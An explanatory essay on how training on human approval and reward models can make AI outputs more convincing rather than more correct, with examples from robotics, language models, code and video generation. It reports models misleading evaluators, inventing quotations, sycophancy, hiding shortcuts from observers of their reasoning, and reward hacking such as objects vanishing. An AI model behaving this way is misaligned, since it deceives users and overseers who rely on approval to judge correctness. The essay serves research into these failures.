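Suppose that raters review 100 outputs, of which 50 are correct, and approve every correct one. If they also approve 10 of the 50 wrong ones by mistake, they approve 60 outputs, and 83 per cent of those are correct. If training then makes the errors more convincing, so that raters approve 40 of the 50 wrong outputs, approval rises to 90 per cent, but only 56 per cent of the approved outputs are correct.

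| | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs approved | Approval | Approved outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 10 of 50 | 60% | 83% |
| Errors become more convincing | 50 | 40 of 50 | 90% | 56% |
| Outputs become more correct | 88 | about 2 of 12 | 90% | 97% |
| Both happen | 70 | 24 of 30 | 94% | 74% |

A developer who sees only the approval column can't tell the second row from the third. The last row may be the most realistic. Users get more correct answers than before but have less reason to trust an answer just because it looks right.

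### A hand in front of the camera

In the best-known example, from the 2017 project, OpenAI's researchers tried to train a simulated robot to grasp an object by having people judge videos of its attempts. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

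A film-maker could have used the robot's solution as it was, because a shot only has to look right from one camera angle. Film crews routinely place hands, props and cameras this way. The solution failed because the goal was to pick up the object.

In a less famous case from Christiano's paper, raters could not see the torques, or twisting forces, at a simulated robot's joints. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques, but the researchers removed this penalty because people judging from video could not take torque into account. This does no harm in a simulation, but on a real robot, two movements that look identical might put very different strains on the motors.

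Some failures come from the reward model rather than the people judging. When the researchers collected all the judgments at the start of training, one program learned to play the video game Pong without losing points or scoring any, so its rallies went on and on. The reward model had learned only part of what people wanted. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people must keep judging new behaviour throughout training. People doing so would notice the endless rallies, but they would not have caught the problem with the hand, because it fooled the people watching it.

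### Did training make evaluators worse?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this second kind of failure. They trained small language models on two tasks, then had people judge the results against known correct answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. Most people take around 15 minutes to read that much, so evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests.

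The team ran the reading task with two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbots' answers. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming. They had noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the AI for programs that passed the two simplest tests in the collection.

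| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' mistakes | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so at least there they were not trying less hard.

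The evaluators' comments showed how training had changed the models. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which alerted evaluators to its errors. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and it invented quotations and statistics that people found convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the three to five tests evaluators tried. In one example, its program passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent but failed the evaluator's early checks.

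When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often. They took this as a sign that the training code worked and that the imperfect rewards had caused the problem.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the original paper's evidence. They reviewed the code and found what they call major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments, reran it and found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute the general idea that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

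The bugs were in the training, not in the human tests. People did accept more wrong outputs from these models, so the study still shows that outputs can become more convincing without becoming more correct. But it is now only weak evidence that ordinary preference training has this effect, or that the effect is as large as the table suggests. The failed replication doesn't rule out the effect either, since Chandna and colleagues reran only one setting.

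### Flattery and hidden shortcuts

Raters can also reward errors they could have spotted. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users at the expense of the truth. In one large set of preference data, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs. Training against reward models fitted to such choices sometimes made answers less truthful. By the formula above, even a small bias like this can have a large effect.

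Sycophancy has also appeared in GPT-4o, a widely used OpenAI model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model so flattering that it was unreliable. This is evidence for both sides, since training produced the fault but users and developers noticed it quickly. Constant praise is, however, easier to notice than a plausible invented statistic.

Pressure on what an observer can see may also hide a fault. In a small training run described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), training on a model's written reasoning raised the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, according to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

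### Video generators tuned on preferences

*Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey of training methods, explains that video generators often produce still scenes and small movements even before preference training, because less motion means less risk of a visible error. A reward model that penalises glitches more than it rewards movement will strengthen this tendency. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) notes that the developers of one generator, LongCat-Video, found that a reward had made its videos static, and responded by combining several rewards.

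*Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (2025) describes two problems with combining rewards: a generator can raise the combined score through shortcuts, and some rewards stop distinguishing good videos from bad ones as training goes on.

Training for too long can undo the early gains. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) trained the same generator with several rewards and tracked its quality. With the PickScore reward, quality soon dropped far below its starting level. With VideoAlign, a reward model made for video, quality rose at first and then gradually fell. The paper's own method kept quality above the starting level throughout, but researchers have more reason to tune their own method carefully than its rivals.

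The same preference data can also help or harm a generator depending on β, which sets the penalty for drifting from the original model. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) compared two versions of DPO. With a constant β, the generator scored well on picture quality, motion and how closely it followed the prompt. When β varied with the stage of noise removal, the generator still won on picture quality and motion but showed clear signs of exploiting the reward.

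These are mostly failures of reward models. A person rating a video of a stormy sea would notice that the water wasn't moving, so the generators had not learned to fool people. To exploit human raters, a generator must make errors that people overlook, and there is some evidence that they overlook errors in physics.

In *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems* (2025), three people rated generated videos from 1 to 5 for physical plausibility, and software measured how well each video preserved quantities that should stay constant, such as energy. Among the 42 videos that were not outright failures, the ratings and measurements had a correlation of −0.16, which was not statistically significant. The true correlation probably lies between about −0.44 and 0.15. That rules out a strong positive relationship, at least for these three judges and videos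 of this quality. A reward model trained on such ratings would have learned almost nothing about conservation of energy.

No one trained a generator on those ratings, so the study shows an opening for exploitation and not exploitation itself.

Other results are more encouraging. *PhysMaster* (2025) reports that DPO made generated videos more physically accurate, with human annotators supplying the preferences for real-world scenes. *SkyReels-V2* (2025), which presents a generator for long films, had people compare the motion in pairs of videos that matched their prompts about equally well and had similar picture quality. The faults listed included broken physical laws. A rater may well prefer a handsome video of a floating cup to an ugly one of a falling cup, but is more likely to judge by the cup's motion if both videos look equally good.

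### How far the comparison with film holds

If the 100 outputs in the worked example were film shots, and "wrong" meant physically impossible, the rise from 60 to 90 per cent approval would be good news, because the audience would believe more of the shots, as the film-makers wanted. The 56 per cent would not matter. But with medical advice or computer code, approval is only a stand-in for what people need, since a program can look right and still crash.

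A director can use a generated wave that no real sea could produce, but a robotics team using the same generator to predict whether a cup will tip over needs accurate physics. Preference training that improves the generator for the director may not help the robotics team, or may make the generator's errors harder to find.

Raters' approval is an imperfect measure even in film. Raters usually judge a few seconds of video without a story, while a director judges whether a shot works in its scene. The static videos from LongCat-Video would have failed by a film-maker's standards too.

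Acceptance thresholds are another lesson from film and games to apply with care. O'Sullivan's team found that people accept sizeable errors in how balls bounce, and a game developer can use that result because a solver's errors don't depend on what players notice. The staircase program responded to people's answers, but only to find the limit for one kind of error, not to find new kinds that people would miss. Preference training can find those new kinds, much as Sims's evolved creatures found the faults in his solver. A threshold measured on ordinary errors may therefore be of little use for judging the errors left after training.

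This doesn't mean that training always makes things worse. Suppose again that 50 of 100 outputs are wrong, with five errors of each of ten kinds. Raters always catch nine of the kinds and never catch the tenth, so they approve 55 outputs. Training could then go in either of two directions:

- The generator learns to correct the nine kinds that raters catch. Now 95 outputs are correct and 5 are wrong.
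- The generator learns to replace those nine kinds with the tenth. Now 50 outputs are correct and 50 are wrong.

In both cases raters approve all 100 outputs and miss every error that remains, so a rise in the share of errors that people miss does not by itself show that training did harm. Wen and colleagues partly allowed for this by comparing only questions that both versions of a model got wrong. The outcome depends on whether the generator can more easily fix a fault or hide it.

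The backflip was easier to get right, because a simulated robot that appears to flip over and land on its foot has almost certainly done so. The robot trained on human judgments flipped more elegantly than one trained on a reward that OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing by hand. With 700 human judgments per task, Christiano's robots did nearly as well on most tasks as robots trained on the true score. On one task, human feedback worked better than artificial feedback that always followed the true score, because the researchers had asked people to favour robots that stood upright. Grasping was different, because moving a hand in front of a camera takes less skill than closing it around an object. A small language model may be in the same position when it can't find the answer in a long passage but can still learn to argue well.

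Untrained viewers can detect physical errors. Those whom Zhang and colleagues tested accepted real clips much more often than faulty ones. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026), twenty people who had passed a screening test compared videos partly on whether objects vanished or passed through barriers, and they gave the same answer on 93.5 per cent of repeated pairs. Consistent raters can still miss the same errors, but a reward model is more likely to learn from them than from people who guess.

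In *Distilling Physical Priors into Streaming World Models* (2026), twelve raters compared videos from an ordinary generator with videos from one trained with extra physical information. In the most lopsided comparison, they preferred the physics-trained generator's physics in 38.1 per cent of judgments and the ordinary one's in 7.1 per cent, a ratio of about five to one. The other 54.8 per cent were ties. Some of the tied pairs may have been equally good and others equally bad, but training a reward model on either kind of tie would pull the two videos' scores together and give it no information about which had the better physics.

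## Training signals that measure more than appearance

Suppose developers could hire perfect judges of realism, who accepted a video only if nobody could tell it from real footage. Their votes would break many of those ties, and a generator trained on them would stop making cups float, because they don't in real footage. But training on the votes would not enable it to predict whether a particular cup in an opening frame is about to tip over. A theorem about restoring damaged pictures shows why better judges of realism can't fix this.

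### When the realistic answer is less accurate

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, studied programs that take a blurred or noisy picture and estimate the original. They scored the programs on two quantities:

- Distortion is the average difference between the program's picture and the original.
- Perceptual quality is how closely the program's pictures, taken as a whole, resemble natural ones. The particular original doesn't matter. If d is the distance between the two collections, from 0 to 1, the best possible observer can tell a restored picture from a natural one with probability ½ + d/2. When d is 0, the observer might as well toss a coin.

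When the damaged picture leaves the original uncertain, no program can do perfectly on both distortion and realism. Blau and Michaeli proved that, for any measure of distortion, reducing the distortion of a program at the limit of what is possible never improves its realism and usually makes it worse.

A single number is enough to show the conflict. Suppose a hidden value is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a program must guess it with no other information. If it always guesses g, its average squared error is

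½(g − 1)² + ½(g + 1)² = 1 + g²

The guess with the lowest average squared error is therefore 0, with an error of 1. But the hidden value is never 0, so an observer can tell that every guess is fake. If the program instead tosses a coin and answers +1 or −1, nobody can tell its answers from real values, but its average squared error rises to 2 because it is right half of the time and off by 2 the other half.

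For squared error, perfect realism never requires more than this doubling. A program can achieve it by drawing at random from the possible originals, in proportion to how likely each is given the damaged picture. There are also compromises. A coin toss between +½ and −½ has an error of 1.25 and looks somewhat more like the real values than 0 does. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the exact limit, which Freirich and colleagues had derived in 2021:

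lowest error = D* + (P* − P)²

D* is the smallest possible error. P* is the distance between the most accurate program's outputs and real values, and P is the distance allowed, up to P*. In the example, D* and P* are both 1. The outputs ±½ are half a unit from the real values, so P is ½ and the formula gives 1.25.

Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 programs that enlarge photographs fourfold. The program with the most realistic results had nearly twice the squared error of the most accurate one.

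A program could even get a perfect score for realism by ignoring its input and returning an unrelated photograph. Similarly, training a video generator on realism alone can at best make its motion physically plausible. Making the motion physically accurate requires information about what would happen in the particular scene. Generators that still make water pile up and plates merge are probably far enough from the theorem's limit to improve in both plausibility and accuracy at once.

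### Rewards from measured motion

Researchers have tried several ways to add that information, such as measuring the motion in a generated video and rewarding the generator when that motion obeys a law of physics.

Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, did this for objects that fall, fly through the air or slide on a ramp. In all these cases, the acceleration is constant. Their software estimates how far things move in the picture between one frame and the next, and the reward penalises the square of

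next movement − 2 × current movement + previous movement

If a ball falls 10, 14 and then 18 pixels, the result is 18 − 28 + 10 = 0, so there is no penalty. If it falls 10, 14 and then 14 pixels, the result is −4 and the penalty is 16. But a ball that has disappeared moves 0, 0 and 0 pixels, so there is no penalty for that either.

The generator found that solution. When Le and colleagues used only this reward, objects vanished, an example of what AI researchers call reward hacking, or raising a score without doing what it was meant to measure. They prevented it by adding a second reward for keeping the picture's contents similar to those of a correct simulation. The changes below are relative to the same generator before it trained on either reward:

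| Reward | Velocity error | Acceleration error | Overlap with the correct position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant acceleration and appearance | −5.9% | −8.5% | +14.8% |
| Constant acceleration only | −2.0% | −23.8% | +5.6% |
| Appearance only | 0.0% | +0.2% | +3.8% |

The version that made objects vanish had by far the lowest acceleration error, so a developer judging by that measure alone would have chosen it. Its overlap score also rose, which suggests that the objects stayed visible in most clips. Using both rewards produced a real but modest improvement. The results compare positions and outlines with those in simulated videos, so they don't measure how the clips looked to people.

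The acceleration rule also covers very little physics. A correct bounce breaks it because the ball's velocity changes abruptly, and a ball that speeds up steadily as it rises satisfies it.

*PhyMotion* (2026) estimates the three-dimensional movement of a person in a generated video, transfers it to a body in the physics engine MuJoCo, and scores how feasible the movement is. The paper reports consistently better human motion after training on this score. A generator might exploit the estimation step, for example by getting a high score for a distorted body because the software fits a sound one to the picture.

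### Comparison with a real recording

Another way is to give the generator the start of a real film and reward it for matching the rest. The reward needs no equations because the film already shows the correct outcome.

*PhysRVG* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses films of real objects colliding, swinging, falling and rolling. The video generator receives five frames and continues the video. Software then tracks the centre of each object in the generated video and measures its average distance from the real object's centre.

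On about 50 test films, the trained generator's objects were 15 pixels off on average, compared with 113 for MAGI-1, another model that starts from video. MAGI-1 had not trained on the team's footage, so it is fairer to compare the generator's own training stages. Ordinary training on that footage cut the error from 163 pixels to 46, probably in part because the generator was now given five frames instead of one. Training with the reward then cut it to 15.

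Picture quality did not suffer, as PhysRVG scored 78.9 on a standard automatic measure and MAGI-1 scored 77.2. But an AI judge rated PhysRVG's physics only slightly higher than MAGI-1's, at 0.44 against 0.38, so a developer who relied on that judge would have missed most of the improvement.

PhysRVG's generator also exploited its plain distance reward by producing simple straight paths and avoiding collisions. To fix this, PhysRVG tripled the weight of errors in the frames where objects collided and doubled it in the frames on either side. It reports that this corrected the collisions, yet the average error fell only from 15.4 to 15.0 pixels. An average over the whole film can therefore hide a failure at the moment of collision.

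*Aligning Physical Reasoning and Video Generation via Coupled Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to more of the scene. Its system, CoDance, trains two parts together, one that works out what should happen and rewrites the prompt, and another that makes the video. The reward compares where and when things move, pixel colours, the distances between tracked points, and when those points come closest to each other.

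CoDance raised its starting model's score on the corrected Physics-IQ test from 34.8 to 48.3. Some of that rise was to be expected, since the reward used much the same measurements as the test. Hu and colleagues therefore also used an AI judge that played no part in training, and the model's score from that judge rose from 31.7 to 61.4. The model's output matched the real film's pixels slightly less closely than before.

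The strongest evidence comes from two robot tasks, adjusting a bottle and clicking a bell, which a robot can't complete by making a convincing video. A controller that used CoDance's internal representation of the scene succeeded in 41.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 14.0 per cent for one that used the starting model's representation.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can penalise a physically valid alternative and that matching the film doesn't guarantee correct physics. If a pencil balanced on its point falls to the left in the film, a generated pencil that falls to the right is just as plausible but loses most of the reward. If the reward were squared pixel error alone, the video with the best average score would be a faint blur of both outcomes, for the same reason that 0 was the best guess for a hidden ±1. Several recordings of the same event would help, but they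 take more work to collect.

### Critics trained by experts

For the many events that have neither a simple equation nor a recording, developers can train an AI critic on expert judgments. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the expert descriptions of faults in *Physion-Eval* this way.

For *WorldPhy*, four annotators with experience in robotics gave over 12,000 ratings to about 2,000 generated robot videos, using seven yes-or-no criteria such as whether solid objects passed through each other. GPT-6 Astra drafted an explanation of each fault, and the annotators checked the drafts. The critic model trained on this data matched 73.7 per cent of human ratings it had not seen, while guessing would match about 50 per cent. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general AI model, matched 71.1 per cent without special training.

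When people compared pairs of whole videos, the critic predicted their choice in 39 of 50 pairs. It predicted 38 of 50 for videos from generators that were not in its training data. The best older reward model predicted 25 and 28, respectively.

The critic was weakest at judging whether objects move plausibly given their support and the forces on them (65.8 per cent) and whether contact causes the right response (69.5 per cent). It also scored all 13 generators in the study lowest on these two criteria. A generator trained against the critic could therefore exploit the critic's errors most where the generator's physics is already poor. Nobody has yet reported training a generator with this critic, so the effect on physical correctness is unknown.

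*CoRe* (2026) shows that a generator trained against a fixed critic can score higher while its videos get worse. The critic had learned from ordinary preference pairs. Over 1,000 training steps, its average score for the generator's videos rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a measure of their motion fell from 68 to 28 and their picture quality fell from 67.9 to 64.2. Halfway through, the critic's average score was 0.753 for generated videos and 0.554 for real ones, so a generator that copied reality perfectly would have scored lower. The paper's remedy is to keep training the critic along with the generator, and expert ratings would probably need similar updating.

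A generator can also be used to score its own videos. *Proprio* (2026) tests how well a generator can remove noise from a video it has made, on the assumption that it will do better when the motion fits what it has learned. The method uses this score to select or refine videos. The generator's Physics-IQ score rose from 32.2 to 37.5 without further training, and people preferred the chosen videos for physical plausibility in about two-thirds of comparisons. But if a generator has learned that water can pile up, it may well give a high score to a video that shows this error.

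Whether an exact check is safer than a critic depends on how much of the task the check covers. *Wan-R1* (2026) trained a generator to make videos that solve mazes, where the path is nearly the whole task. The generator learned to exploit an AI judge, while rewards computed from the path worked better. The best of these rewards gave credit for partial progress along the correct route, because rewarding only success or failure gave the generator too little guidance. In image generation, a check covers only part of what people want from a picture. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that reward hacking was typically worse with checkable rewards than with human preferences, because the generator left out or simplified backgrounds that the check did not measure.

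### A solver for the motion and a generator for the look

Developers can avoid teaching a generator physics by letting a solver compute the motion. Chen, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Composer*, combined the two for liquids in three steps:

1. A basic fluid solver computes the flow. It preserves volume but leaves out surface tension and viscosity.
2. Ordinary graphics software turns the result into a plain grey video.
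3. A video generator repaints the grey video to match a written description, adding colour, foam and bubbles. It follows a map of distances from the camera for the first fifth of its steps, to settle the broad shapes, and a line drawing after that, to keep the droplets.

They made 176 videos from 20 simulations, each simulation taking at most half an hour and each video ten minutes. The results followed the solver's motion much more closely than videos from text alone, with a similarity to the grey video of 0.69 against 0.46, where 1 is a perfect match. When GPT-4o rated physical realism from ten frames of each video, however, it put the text-only generator, Wan 2.1, ahead overall:

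| Scene | Text only | Fluid Composer |
|---|---|---|
| One liquid | 0.775 | 0.807 |
| Liquid and solid objects | 0.794 | 0.724 |
| Two liquids mixing | 0.805 | 0.769 |
| All | 0.793 | 0.740 |

Fluid Composer did better when the scene contained only what its solver could simulate. In one scene with a solid object, where a jet of water hit a muddy face, the text-only generator made the head move and the eyes blink. Fluid Composer left the face still because nobody had animated it. The text-only version looks more natural, but an artist can't direct the movement.

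GPT-4o also rated the visual quality of Fluid Composer's videos slightly lower, at 0.773 against 0.798. In a survey with 70 responses, people said these videos followed the simulation best, with what the paper calls a minimal loss of visual quality.

Neither comparison tests the finished water against a real experiment. The solver doesn't compute the foam or the bubbles, and how fast two liquids mix depends on a setting the user chooses. These details are visually plausible at best. An engineer could use the solver's output for the broad flow, allowing for the solver's errors, but not for the foam.

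The video model may also fail to follow the simulated motion, and *3DPhysVideo* (2026) points out that a physics simulator is no help when that happens. In *PhysLoop* (2026), an AI agent sets up a scene, a solver computes the motion, and software checks the result before a video model refines its appearance. Those checks can't catch faults that the video model adds afterwards. Correct equations can also give a wrong answer if the agent starts with the wrong mass or friction. And if developers trained the agent on viewers' approval, it could learn to choose unlikely starting conditions that produce a pleasing result, much as artists do when they rerun a simulation with different starting conditions until they like the result.

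### Checks for text and code

For computer code, the closest equivalent to measuring motion is running the program and testing its output. These tests can also be too narrow. If the reward for a sorting program depends only on whether the returned list is in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes every time, just as a vanished ball satisfies the constant-acceleration rule. The developer must also require the output to contain everything that was in the input, and can keep some of the tests hidden.

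Formal proofs allow a stronger check. A proof checker accepts an argument only if every step follows from the rules, so a confident style can't make up for a gap. But it can still accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. For example, a proof that a sorting program's output is always in order doesn't rule out a program that deletes every item. Someone still has to check that the statement matches the intended requirement.

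The other remedies also have counterparts in text, though each is weaker. A developer can compare a translation with one by a professional, but a sentence has many good translations, and the comparison may penalise those that differ from the professional's, just as CoDance's reward penalises a pencil that falls the other way. Doctors or lawyers can train a critic to find errors in their fields, but a generator may then learn to make the errors that the critic misses. A language model can pass a calculation to a program and write the explanation itself. The figures are then as reliable as the program and its inputs, but the explanation may still include a wrong conclusion.

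Uncertain facts create the same conflict as the hidden ±1. If the evidence can't settle whether a letter dates from 1850 or 1870, the accurate answer is that it could be either. A rater who judges the answer by how much it resembles an ordinary catalogue entry may prefer a single date, which would be wrong half the time.

Some outputs can't be checked during training. A forecast for 2040 will have a correct answer eventually, but too late to use as a reward now. Advice to change careers may never have one, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the person had stayed. Experts can check the facts and reasoning in such advice, but the overall verdict still depends on judgment. A short story has no correct answer either, but the reader's approval is a large part of what the writer wants, as the audience's approval is in film.
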